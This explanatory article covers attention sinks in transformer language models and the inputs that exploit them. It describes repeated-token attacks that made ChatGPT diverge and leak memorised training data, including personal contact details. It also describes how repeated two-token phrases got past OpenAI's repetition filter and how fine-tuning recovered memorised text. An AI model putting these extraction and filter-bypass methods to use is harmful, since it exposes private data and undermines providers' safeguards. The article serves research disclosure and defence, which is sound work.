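# Attention-sink attacks on transformers: inputs that imitate the first token, and the defences against them

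## What an attention sink is and why models form one

Transformers, the neural networks behind most large language models, use attention to carry information from one part of a text to another. Trained models give a large share of that attention to the first piece of the text, whatever it is. A piece of text that draws attention out of proportion to its meaning is called an attention sink. The name dates from 2023, but *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2019 that had already described the pattern in earlier language models as "null attention" and a "no-op". Sinks became a security concern because some inputs create them where the model would normally have none, which draws attention away from the content.

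### Attention, and weights that must sum to one

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. The running total is called the token's residual stream, or hidden state. Many models also place a special beginning-of-sequence token (BoS) before every input, so the first word a user types is the second item in the sequence.

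A layer has two parts. The feed-forward part works on each token separately: each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the hidden state and adds a fixed direction to it in return. The attention part is the only place where tokens exchange information. It consists of many heads working in parallel, and every head computes three smaller vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key, divided by √d (d is the length of these vectors), gives a score s(i,j). The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

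A(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / [exp(s(i,1)) + exp(s(i,2)) + … + exp(s(i,i))]

Token i then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The sum in the denominator stops at i because the causal mask lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can therefore attend only to itself. To encode word order, Llama and many other models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys through angles that grow with position. As a result, position affects a score only through the distance between the two tokens.

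Softmax weights are positive and sum to one. Suppose a head has nothing useful to contribute to the third token, and that token's scores with all three tokens are 0. Each weight is then 1/3. Lowering all three scores to −5 doesn't change the weights, because the common factor cancels. If the three values are the single numbers 0, 6 and 3, the head still adds their average, 3, to the residual stream. If the first score rises to 4 and the others stay at 0, the weights become roughly 0.965, 0.018 and 0.018, since exp(4) is about 54.6, and the output falls to 0.16. The weights still sum to one, but nearly all the weight is now on a token whose value is zero.

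### The streaming experiment

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across attention sinks while looking for an efficient way to run models on endless conversations. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, and a simple way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones. They tested this on Llama-2-13B with a 65,000-token book and a cache of 1,024 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token (a perplexity of 5 corresponds to an even choice among five candidates). Perplexity was 5158.07 when the cache held only recent tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020. The cache was the same size in both cases, so limited memory cannot explain the difference.

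The first tokens matter because of their position rather than their content. When Xiao and colleagues replaced them with four line breaks, perplexity was only 5.60. Removing the first tokens harmed some models much more than others. In a longer test with a cache of 2,048 tokens, it raised perplexity from 14.99 to 460.29 for MPT-7B, but only from 12.12 to 17.90 for Falcon-7B.

One explanation for attention sinks is that softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, even when the head has no use for some of that attention. The excess goes to the first tokens because every later token can attend to them. On this account, evicting the first tokens removes most of the softmax denominator, which raises the weights on the remaining tokens to values that never occurred in training.

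### Massive activations and the sink metric

Sink tokens have very different hidden states from their neighbours. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a handful of hidden-state entries are enormous, and defines a massive activation as an entry whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry reached 2,622 against a median of 0.2, and at most four entries out of some 40,000 qualified. These were in two fixed dimensions, appeared abruptly at layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

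The massive activations also appeared on particular tokens. In LLaMA2-13B, they appeared only on the starting token. In LLaMA2-7B, they also appeared on the first full stop or line break, and in Mixtral-8x7B on other delimiters and words such as "and" and "of" as well. Attention concentrated on these same tokens. The sink is therefore usually the first token, but other tokens can be sinks even in ordinary text.

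The model depends on these few massive activations, but they carry almost no information about the particular text. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero in LLaMA2-7B at the layer where they first appear, perplexity on Wikipedia text went from 5.47 to infinity, and mean accuracy on a set of question-answering tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values instead left both figures practically unchanged.

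A sink token attracts attention because a couple of entries in its hidden state are far larger than the rest. Before each attention step, the model normalises every hidden state to a standard size, which leaves the sink token with a vector made up almost entirely of those entries. This vector is nearly the same for every sink token in every text, so its key is nearly constant too, and heads can learn queries that point towards it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the large entries to a few early feed-forward blocks, which amplify any token whose hidden state lines up with a certain direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrows the trigger down to a single channel in the input of such a block, the same one for every text that a given model reads. Early layers normally bring the first token into the state that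 triggers amplification, but the steps from amplification to attention do not depend on the token being first, and an attacker can exploit this.

To compare models one needs a number, and the usual one comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For a text of T tokens and a single head, they average the attention that token k receives from itself and from every later token:

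α(k) = [A(k,k) + A(k+1,k) + … + A(T,k)] / (T − k + 1)

The head counts as having a sink at k if α(k) exceeds a threshold ε, and the sink metric is the percentage of all heads in the model that have one. Gu and colleagues chose ε = 0.3 and held the text length T fixed, for example at 64. They concede that 0.3 is not derived from any principle, but it is well above the value of about 0.07 that the first token of a 64-token text would get from a head that spread its attention evenly over the visible tokens.

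By this measure, 99.02% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B had a sink on the first token, compared with 77.00% in the older GPT2-XL. When the input was random tokens instead of natural language, the LLaMA3-8B figure fell only to 91.23%. In a small model that Gu and colleagues trained from scratch, sinks appeared between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into a chat model, has little effect. LLaMA2-7B scored 92.47% before it and 92.88% after.

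A model can form a sink without a BoS token. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters with and without a BoS token fixed in first place. Without it, the sink formed on whatever token came first, and the sink metric was about 65%. With it, the metric rose to 90.84%, but the model relied on the BoS token. Removing it at inference cut the metric to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

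### A way to do nothing, or a brake on mixing

Two accounts of what sinks are for have the most support. The older one, illustrated by the numerical example above, is that a sink lets a head do nothing. Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, treated the lack of this option as a bug in the softmax formula and proposed adding 1 to the denominator so that the weights can sum to less than one. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that uses a sink this way. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to BoS. BoS has the smallest value vector in the sequence and the apostrophe has the largest, so the head writes a strong update after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise. Gu and colleagues found that the first token in LLaMA3-8B also combines a key well aligned with the queries and an unusually small value. They also trained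 models of up to a billion parameters with an attention function whose weights need not sum to one, and no sinks emerged.

A sink token does add a little to the tokens that attend to it. Sun and colleagues found that sink tokens in LLaMA2-7B add nearly the same vector to every token, so they act as a constant bias rather than a zero. The difference matters little here, because a constant carries no information from the text either. Image models pose a more serious complication. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) sorted the sinks of a large vision transformer by the size of their values and found two groups. In the early and middle layers, the values were less than a fifth of the normal size. In deeper layers they were of normal size, and the sink broadcast a shared update to the whole image. Vision transformers have no causal mask, so the result does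 not transfer directly to language models, but it does mean that a stripe in an attention map is not enough to show that a head is idle. It also remains unclear how training shrinks the values of sink tokens, as the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes.

The newer account, from Barbero and colleagues, is that sinks help prevent too much mixing between tokens. Every attention step blends tokens together, which Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares to brushing dollops of paint into swirls and eventually into one colour. Residual connections slow this down by adding each token's earlier state back in. On this view, sinks slow it further. Barbero and colleagues bound the influence that a small change in token i can have on token j after L layers. The bound is a constant to the power L, multiplied by the sum, over all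 paths from i to j, of the product of the attention weights along each path. Attention that goes to a sink is missing from the paths between content tokens, so the bound shrinks.

They tested this on Gemma 7B by changing one word of a prompt, "greatest" to "best", and measuring how far the change spread through the other tokens' hidden states. It spread much further without BoS. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their own training runs show that a model trained with a fixed BoS breaks down when it is missing, and a broken model might mix information between tokens too much for reasons unrelated to the purpose of sinks.

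A better test of this account is its prediction that deeper models and models trained on longer texts need stronger sinks. Among small models that saw the same total amount of text, those trained on passages of 128 tokens formed essentially no sinks, and the sink metric rose with passage length until it levelled off. In the Llama 3.1 family, at a stricter threshold of 0.8, the share of heads with a sink was 45.97% at 8 billion parameters, 73.49% at 70 billion and 78.29% at 405 billion. Both results fit the prediction, but the Llama models also differ in width and number of heads, so the comparison cannot show that depth is the cause.

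In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) examine whether denser attention makes tokens more alike. The matrices that process the values can in principle undo the blending, but this was rare in the trained language models they measured, and in most heads more even attention did make tokens more similar. The danger of mixing explains why heads should keep tokens apart, but not why they do it with a sink, because a head could also avoid mixing if each token attended to itself, a pattern that real models do show. Their explanation is that training penalises large weights, and over a wide range of conditions a sink requires smaller weights than the self-attending pattern.

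The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. A head that does nothing also mixes no information between tokens, so the first account describes how a sink helps a single head, and the second gives a reason why many idle heads would be useful in a deep model.

### A proof that some tasks require a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that softmax transformers need a sink to solve one kind of task, so a better optimiser could not avoid it. The task is an idealised version of what the apostrophe head does. A sequence begins with BoS and contains one trigger token at a random position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, including the trigger but not BoS. Everywhere else it must output zero.

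Ran-Milo shows that if a single-layer softmax model performs this task almost without error, then, with probability as close to one as desired, it places almost all its attention on BoS at every position other than the trigger. The proof is by contradiction. If a noticeable share of attention fell on an ordinary token at such a position, the output could be near zero only if the model mapped that token's value to nearly zero. The model would have to do this for a range of ordinary tokens, some with clearly different content. At the trigger, however, it must output an average that depends on that content, and it cannot recover differences that its value map has erased. For models with several layers, the theorem is weaker and guarantees a sink only at one or more positions in at least one layer. ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not require the weights to sum to one,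 solves the same task with no attention on BoS.

The assumptions are restrictive. Each token carries a label that marks it as BoS, trigger or ordinary, and the rest of its content is drawn independently at random from a continuous distribution of bounded density. The error is the worst case over all inputs. The theorems cover attention-only models, without feed-forward layers or residual connections, though Ran-Milo also trained small two- and four-layer models with residual connections and found strong sinks in most heads. Súkeník and colleagues object to a further premise, that any pair of tokens that can occur somewhere in a sequence can also occur at positions two and three. They recover the theorem from a more general result, which allows for position encodings, and show that under mild conditions a head outputs zero for some tokens if and only if those tokens attend to a sink. The theorem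 is therefore better supported than it was by the first version of the proof, but it does not establish how many heads in a working language model perform tasks of this kind.

### Inputs that create sinks

If a model relies on having one sink in a known place, an input that produces others can disturb it. A sink-inducing input is any input that makes tokens other than the natural first one become attention sinks. Taken literally, this includes an ordinary full stop in LLaMA2-7B, which does no harm. But when Gu and colleagues fed LLaMA and Mistral models a single token repeated many times, the sink metric for the first position fell from above 90% to zero, because all the copies developed massive activations and attention dispersed among them.

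An attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights to deliver such an input, only a way to get text, or for some models an image, into the model's context. A user of a chat service can do this directly. Someone who writes a web page, an e-mail or a shared file can do it when the model reads that document for another person. If that person asked for a summary, they may never see the passage that disrupted it.

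## 2023: Repeating one word makes a chat model go off course

The simplest sink-inducing input is one word repeated many times. People noticed its effects on chat models before anyone connected them with attention sinks. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) recount in *Bye Bye Bye* that in April 2023 the file-storage company Dropbox found that long runs of repeated characters in a prompt could make OpenAI's chat models ignore their instructions. By October the company had traced the effect to repeated tokens. In one test, its staff put 16,000 copies of a word between two questions. GPT-3.5 ignored the first question and wrote the same odd sentence repeatedly until it reached its length limit.

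Another team found the weakness by asking a model to repeat a word, rather than by giving it repeated text. On 11 July 2023, Milad Nasr noticed that ChatGPT sometimes behaved strangely when a prompt told it to say a word several times. Three weeks later, he and his colleagues compared its output with a public training dataset and found long passages that appeared in both, according to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, their account for general readers. They told OpenAI on 30 August, waited 90 days and published on 28 November. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) describe how a model drifts into unrelated text when it has to repeat a word or reads a long repetition. This behaviour has become known as repeated-token divergence.

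Divergence, in which the model starts producing unrelated text, is easy to confuse with leakage and with the formation of a sink. Leakage occurs when some of that text is a copy of the model's training data. A sink forms when the repeated tokens start to attract attention inside the network. Divergence is visible in the output, but proving leakage requires something to compare the output with, and seeing a sink requires access to the model's internals. Nasr and colleagues measured divergence and leakage in ChatGPT, but they could not check for a sink because they had no access to its internals.

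### Memorised text that chat training had hidden

The usual way to make a language model leak training data is to give it a short random snippet and let it continue. Nasr and colleagues did this with five-token snippets from Wikipedia and measured how much of the output belonged to long passages copied word for word from known text. The share was 0.789% of tokens for LLaMA 65B, 0.031% for the small model OPT 1.3B, and only 0.02% for ChatGPT, which then ran on gpt-3.5-turbo.

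ChatGPT might have memorised very little, or its chat training might have hidden what it had memorised. A chat service places the user's text inside a dialogue, so the model answers a snippet instead of continuing it, and further training teaches the model to decline some requests. It looked more likely that chat training was hiding memorised text, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model without the conversational training, copied 0.852% of its tokens.

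Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever got around its chat training. It wrote the word several hundred times and then began producing other text. Most was nonsense, but some was copied from the web. Copied text made up roughly 3% of tokens, about 150 times the rate when the model was prompted with random snippets. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis by one of the co-authors, notes that ChatGPT stopped repeating the word and produced other text almost every time, but that this text included training data in only a fraction of those cases.

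### Telling leaked text from invented text

OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers compared its output with nine terabytes of text merged from four public training datasets. They counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens, or about 38 words, appeared there verbatim. They chose 50 after looking at news articles written later than one of the largest datasets. Apart from direct quotations, the articles never shared more than 25 consecutive tokens with older text, and the researchers doubled that figure to be safe. They also excluded output with little variety, such as lists of numbers.

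To search so much text, the researchers built a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Because the list is sorted, a program can find a passage by repeatedly halving the range left to search. The array took up 45 terabytes, and the whole computation ran for three weeks on one machine with 176 cores.

This method misses many matches. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 pieces of ChatGPT output, they found 150 online, but only 70 were in their own collection. A match also does not prove that ChatGPT trained on a passage, only that the passage existed on the web, though another experiment suggests that this matters little overall. The researchers gave the openings of the 1,000 longest passages to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 75% of them, so it had evidently memorised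 the same text. ChatGPT did this for only 3.5% of the same openings, although it had produced every one of these passages after diverging. A tester using ordinary prompts would have concluded that it had memorised almost nothing.

The team recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages with $200 worth of queries. The peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 for the same sum. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long. Others were poems, computer code and people's contact details. The team checked 15,000 outputs for the 2023 paper and found memorised personal information in 16.9% of them. The later version counted only phone numbers and e-mail addresses and found them in 9.5% of outputs.

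An attacker could have recovered more, but how much is uncertain. The 2023 paper suggests about a gigabyte, assuming new passages would keep appearing at the rate observed in the open model GPT-Neo 6B. A standard statistical method gave a lower bound of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences, but the researchers consider this far too low because they had so few samples.

### Only some words worked

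Repeating some words produced training text over 164 times as often as repeating others. Nasr and colleagues found that this was because some words made ChatGPT diverge less often, and some led to less copied text even when it did diverge.

Words of more than one token never made ChatGPT go off course. It either kept repeating them correctly or replied that doing so would not be productive. The researchers could measure the difference more precisely in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct because OpenAI provided its token probabilities. For single-token words, the probability that the model would write the word again fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repetitions. For words of two or three tokens, it was still above 99% after several thousand. So neither the length of the output nor the strangeness of the request can explain the failure. The exact repetition of a single token seems to matter,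 but Nasr and colleagues could not explain why.

### An early resemblance to the BoS token

Nasr and colleagues suspected that a long repetition affects the model much as an end-of-text marker does. During pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, developers often join several documents into one example and put this marker between them, so the model learns to disregard everything before it. If they are right, the repetition makes the model disregard the conversation and write as if a new document had begun, even though OpenAI prevents users from entering the marker themselves.

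They tested this on LLaMA 7B, an open model in which the BoS token plays a comparable role. They gave it a single token repeated many times and measured the cosine similarity between the last-layer query at each position and the query of the BoS token. Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The queries of the repeated tokens quickly approached that of the BoS token, but this did not happen in text the model had generated normally. Similar internal states lead to similar next-token predictions, which would fit the idea of a reset.

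The experiment's evidence was suggestive but limited. LLaMA 7B diverged when it repeated a token but did not emit training data, so it reproduced only part of ChatGPT's behaviour. The measurement came from the last layer, after almost all the processing, so it could not show where the resemblance arose. It also did not show that a sink had formed, because that depends on a token's key rather than its query.

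To explain the leakage, Nasr and colleagues suggested that OpenAI might have trained ChatGPT on the same text many times. Models trained for more passes over their data memorise more of it, but OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained ChatGPT. The researchers presented their explanations as speculation and invited others to investigate. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) later traced the divergence to the circuit that marks the first token.

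### Other models diverge but rarely leak

The peer-reviewed version extended the test to 12 open models. All of them diverged, at rates from 32.3% for OPT 1.3B to 85.3% for Pythia 1.4B, two models of similar size. Divergence almost never led to memorised text, doing so in less than 0.05% of cases for the two Pythia models and less than 0.14% for LLaMA 65B. Yet both families had memorised plenty of text, which they reproduced when prompted with random snippets.

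Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved similarly. Nasr and colleagues collected 3,750 outputs, of which 44% diverged. Copies of training data made up 0.35% of the tokens in the divergent outputs and came from just 23 documents. The experiment cost $113, or about $5 per document, compared with less than a cent per passage for ChatGPT. Repetition worked much more widely for throwing models off their task than for stealing training data, which it did cheaply against one version of ChatGPT but hardly at all against the other models that the team tested.

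The same team also caused leakage without repetition. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples, to turn gpt-3.5-turbo back into a model that simply continues text. The share of copied tokens rose to 16.9%. The method also worked on GPT-4, where their repetition attack had failed.

### OpenAI's filters

Most of what is publicly known about OpenAI's response comes from people who tested its services. Soon after the 2023 paper, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT had begun to flag such requests. The written terms did not mention repetition, as Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation of its terms* pointed out, but they did prohibit automated data extraction. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why*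 describes tests by Business Insider in which the chatbot declined the request. None of these reports establishes whether OpenAI had retrained the model or put a filter in front of it.

In January 2024, a filter on OpenAI's API rejected prompts that contained too many copies of a single token, but Breitenbach and Wood found that repeated two-token phrases still got through. One such phrase led GPT-3.5 to write parts of the manual for a software tool named in the phrase. Another led GPT-4 to write a passage from the Book of Genesis.

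A difference between the experiments may explain why this result appears to contradict the finding that only single-token words work. Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write the word repeatedly, whereas Dropbox put thousands of copies of the phrase into the prompt. When Dropbox instead asked GPT-4 to write a two-token phrase forever, the model repeated it correctly for more than 10,700 tokens before the connection timed out.

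The evidence for leakage is also weaker here than in the original study. The longest exact match with the software manual was 43 tokens, below the 50-token threshold. The biblical passage was close to a published translation but not identical, and it did not appear on every attempt. OpenAI nevertheless confirmed both results as training-data extraction vulnerabilities. Dropbox had reported them on 24 January, and by 29 January the filter also blocked repeated phrases. OpenAI had also added a time limit for long-running requests.

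Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their particular attack no longer worked, but that the problem of divergence remained. A filter on repeated words stops one exploit, but the model still tends to diverge and still retains what it has memorised, as *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* had already warned.

*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) supports this with a later test. Using a technique for getting requests past input filters, the researchers made Gemini 2.5 Flash diverge in the familiar way, but GPT-5-mini kept repeating the word. They did not try to extract training data, which they considered prohibitively expensive given the earlier Gemini results, so the experiment did not measure leakage from either model. There appears to be no published test of repeated-token divergence on the frontier models of 2026, and it is not publicly known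 whether they still diverge.

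## March 2025: How a model recognises its first token, and why repetition misleads it

Nasr and colleagues had seen that a repeated token comes to resemble the BoS token, but only in the last layer of LLaMA 7B, which didn't show where the resemblance began. In March 2025, Yona and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley traced it to the start of the network. They found that the first attention layer of LLaMA-2 marks the first token in a way that also marks the later copies in a long run of identical tokens. Neurons in the next layer then enlarge the hidden state of every marked token, which turns it into a sink.

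Yona and colleagues presented the work that July at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The abstract differs from the preprint's only in wording. Federico Barbero, who had also led the work on how sinks limit mixing, is no longer listed as an author.

### Repeated tokens resemble first tokens

Yona and colleagues began with attention maps of LLaMA-2-7B, which show how much attention each token receives. They averaged the maps over all the heads in a layer and compared ordinary sentences with text that repeated the word "the". In the ordinary sentences, the first token received far more attention than the rest. In the repetitive text, the copies of "the" received about as much as a first token normally does. This happened in two early layers, a middle layer and the last one, so the effect persists through the network.

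The sink metric falls to zero when the whole input is a single repeated token, because the copies split the attention among them. A token that attends equally to a hundred copies gives each about 1% of its attention, far below the metric's 30% threshold for counting a token as a sink.

The researchers next measured the norm of each token's hidden state, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In LLaMA-2, the BoS token has a very large norm from the second layer onwards, while ordinary tokens, taken from a collection of Shakespeare's text, have small ones. The norm of a repeated token started low and grew with the number of repetitions until it was close to that of BoS. The same happened in LLaMA-1, Llama 3 and Mistral. Because the growth was gradual, an explanation has to account for why the hundredth copy of a token has a norm closer to that of BoS than the tenth does.

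### How the first layer marks the first token

RoPE conveys only the distance between tokens, and a token enters the network with the same vector wherever it stands. A model that uses RoPE therefore has no direct record of which token comes first. LLaMA-2 still marks the first token, even when it is not BoS. According to Yona and colleagues, the causal mask makes this possible.

In the first attention layer, a token's query is nearly perpendicular to its own key. Their dot product is close to zero, which gives the token a low score with itself, so the heads give more weight to other tokens. The researchers call these heads "other token detectors". But the first token has no other token to attend to, so all its attention goes to itself regardless of the score.

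Suppose, for illustration, that every token scores 0 with itself and 3 with any other token. The second token in a text then gives itself 1/(1 + e³) of its attention, or about 4.7%, and the fourth gives itself 1.6%. The first token gives itself 100%. If all the scores were equal, the second token would give itself 50%, and the first token would stand out much less.

As a result, the first token receives its own value vector from these heads, while later tokens receive mostly the values of other tokens. After this layer, the hidden states of first tokens and later tokens are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide them without error. That alone would be weak evidence, because in a space of thousands of dimensions a flat boundary can divide almost any modest number of points. But Yona and colleagues also found a single neuron in the first feed-forward block that separates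 the two groups perfectly, so the network already contains a component that responds to the difference.

The layer therefore detects a sequence with only one distinct token. In ordinary text, only the first position fits this description, but when a token is repeated, later positions can fit it too.

### Sink neurons

The mark doesn't yet attract attention. For that, a later feed-forward block has to enlarge the marked token's hidden state. A neuron in LLaMA-2's feed-forward blocks compares the hidden state x with two stored patterns, w_in and w_gate, and multiplies the results. It then adds its own fixed direction, w_out, to the residual stream in proportion to the product:

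output = σ(w_in · x) × (w_gate · x) × w_out

The function σ suppresses negative numbers and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The neuron multiplies two matches, so it adds about four times as much to a token that fits both patterns twice as well. A single neuron can therefore add almost nothing to most tokens and a very large amount to a few.

To find the neurons responsible, Yona and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their contribution to the BoS token and took the top few as candidates. They then ablated the candidates, setting their output to zero, and kept those whose removal sharply reduced the norms of repeated tokens. They named these sink neurons. In LLaMA-2, the test used 1,200 repeats of six different tokens. Ablation reduced the norms of both the BoS token and the repeated tokens in LLaMA-2, LLaMA-1, Llama 3 and Mistral.

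The ablation is the best evidence in the paper because removing the same neuron takes the large norm away from both repeated tokens and first tokens. Attention maps and norms show only that the two look alike, which could have two different causes. The candidate neurons were ranked using BoS alone, so there was no guarantee that any of them would matter for repetition.

The sink neurons of LLaMA-2-7B are in its second layer, where Sun and colleagues had seen massive activations appear abruptly. In later layers, a repeated token that has activated the sink neurons attracts attention like any other sink.

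### Why a long run of copies looks like a single token

RoPE doesn't change value vectors, so every copy of a token has the same value vector in the first layer. Any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. In a text made up only of copies of one token, each copy would therefore receive the same attention output as the first, and the layer would mark them all as the first token.

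In a real prompt, the run follows other text, such as a BoS token, an instruction or a conversation. The tokens in this prefix have different value vectors from the copies, so as long as the prefix keeps much of the attention weight, the copies receive a blend and don't look like first tokens. But the prefix has a fixed length, so its share of the weight shrinks as the run grows. If k prefix tokens and n copies all have equal scores, the prefix gets k/(k + n) of the last copy's attention. The table gives this share for k = 3, both with equal scores and with each prefix token scoring 3 higher than each copy.

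| Copies (n) | Weight on the prefix, equal scores | Weight on the prefix, prefix scores 3 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 23% | 85.8% |
| 100 | 2.9% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5.7% |

The last column is probably closer to the heads in LLaMA-2, which give more weight to tokens that differ from the current one. In a long run of one repeated token, the only such tokens are in the prefix. This delays the effect but doesn't prevent it. With equal scores, ten copies are enough to take most of the weight from the prefix, while in the last column it takes between ten and a hundred.

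The ratio of k to n matters more than either number. With equal scores, 300 prefix tokens and 1,000 copies leave 23% of the weight on the prefix, as do 3 prefix tokens and 10 copies. So a repetition may have to be much longer to disturb a model later in a conversation than at the start.

### The convergence theorem

Yona and colleagues prove a formal version of this argument. When a sequence consists of k fixed prefix tokens followed by n copies of a token x, the transformer's representation of the last copy approaches its representation of x when x is the only token, as n grows without limit.

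For a single layer, they also bound how far apart the two can be:

‖zₙ − z*‖ ≤ 2rk · exp(δ) / n

Here zₙ is the state of the last copy after the attention step, z* is the state of x after the same step when x stands alone, and the vertical bars denote the length of the difference. The number r is the length of the longest value vector, k is the number of prefix tokens and n is the number of copies. The constant δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores the attention step can produce. Doubling the number of copies halves the bound.

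The proof starts from a limit in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) on how much weight any one token can receive. If all scores lie between m and M, a token's weight is a fraction whose numerator is at most exp(M). With at least n tokens in view, the denominator is at least n · exp(m), so no weight can exceed exp(δ)/n, where δ = M − m. This limit shrinks as n grows, so a long enough text dilutes the weight of even a token that the head strongly favours.

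The k prefix tokens together thus receive a total weight p of at most k · exp(δ)/n. Write v for the value of the repeated token. The copies hold the remaining weight, 1 − p, and since they all have the value v, they contribute (1 − p)v. A lone x receives v. The residual connection adds the same vector in both cases, so it cancels, and the difference is

(weighted sum of the prefix values) − p · v

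Neither part can be longer than pr, so the difference is at most 2pr. Substituting the limit on p gives the bound. The proof assumes that the feed-forward block that follows is Lipschitz continuous, so the block can enlarge the difference by at most a constant factor.

The theorem guarantees that the last copy will come to look like a lone token, but it doesn't give the number of copies this takes. With k = 3 and a gap of 3, the bound on the prefix's weight at 1,000 copies is 6.0%, close to the true 5.7%. At 10 copies the bound is 603%, which is uninformative because a weight can't exceed 100%. The bound also grows exponentially with the gap δ, so a wider gap makes it useless for any realistic prompt. With a gap of 10, it would stay above 100% until the run reached about 66,000 copies.

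### What the theorem requires of the position encoding

The result depends on two assumptions about the positional encoding. The encoding must act only on queries and keys, because otherwise copies of a token at different positions would have different values, and their average would not equal the value of a single copy. It must also keep the attention scores bounded, or δ could grow with the length of the text. RoPE meets both conditions because it only rotates queries and keys, and rotation doesn't change a vector's length.

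GPT-2 violates the first assumption. It adds a learned position vector to each token before the first layer, so copies of the same token enter the network with different vectors. Gu and colleagues found that GPT2-XL still sends much of its attention to the first token when the input is one token repeated. When they replaced the first token's position vector with that of another position, the sink metric for the first token fell from 62.28% to between 0.20% and 10.97%, depending on the position used. When they instead swapped the position vectors of the first token and another token, the sink moved to the other token. GPT2-XL therefore identifies the first token by its position vector, which repetition doesn't change. Barbero and colleagues' account of what sinks are for could apply equally to both models, but the weakness to repetition depends on how a model identifies its first token.

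### From one layer to many

Yona and colleagues extend the result to many layers less carefully. They argue by induction that if the last copy is close to a lone token after one layer, it will also be close after the next, since each layer is Lipschitz continuous. But the next layer's output for the last copy depends on all the tokens before it, including early copies that are still far from the limit, and the written proof compares only the last token's state.

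The gap looks repairable. Because of the causal mask, the state of the tenth copy doesn't depend on how many copies follow it. So for any chosen degree of closeness, only a fixed number of early copies fall short, however long the run becomes. If these are counted as part of the prefix, the same dilution argument applies to the longer prefix. This recovers the convergence but not the simple rate of 1/n. The gap matters little for the circuit in LLaMA-2, because the confusion arises in the first layer, where the short proof is enough.

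### Convergence in practice

A limit as n goes to infinity might not apply to prompts of ordinary length, so Yona and colleagues measured the convergence in LLaMA-2. They computed the first attention layer's output for a single token with no BoS before it and for the same token repeated 500 times after BoS and a short prefix, then took the length of the difference. For all four tokens they tried, the difference shrank within a few hundred repetitions.

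Most of the models need more repeats before the copies become sinks. Yona and colleagues report how many repeats each model needed and where its sink neurons are. They number the layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer.

| Model | Repeats needed for a sink | Layer of the sink neurons | Number of sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 450 | 2 | 1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,200 | 1 | 2 |
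| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 | 1 | 2 |

The numbers are rough, since they are round and norms grow gradually, but they still differ almost ninefold between LLaMA-1 and Llama 3. This difference is consistent with the theorem, because δ and the sizes of the values vary between models, but the theorem does not explain why Llama 3 is so much more resistant.

The circuit could explain a result from 2023, when Nasr and colleagues made ChatGPT diverge by having it repeat a single-token word, but never with a longer word. When a word has two tokens, the run alternates between two values, so the last token receives a mixture that doesn't approach either value, however long the run becomes. This explanation is consistent with the result, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether ChatGPT had such a circuit. The explanation fits less well with the two-token phrases that Dropbox used to get past OpenAI's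 filter. They may have worked because different tokens can stand in for one another if the same first-layer head handles them, which is the principle of the cluster attack.

### From sinks to divergence and leakage

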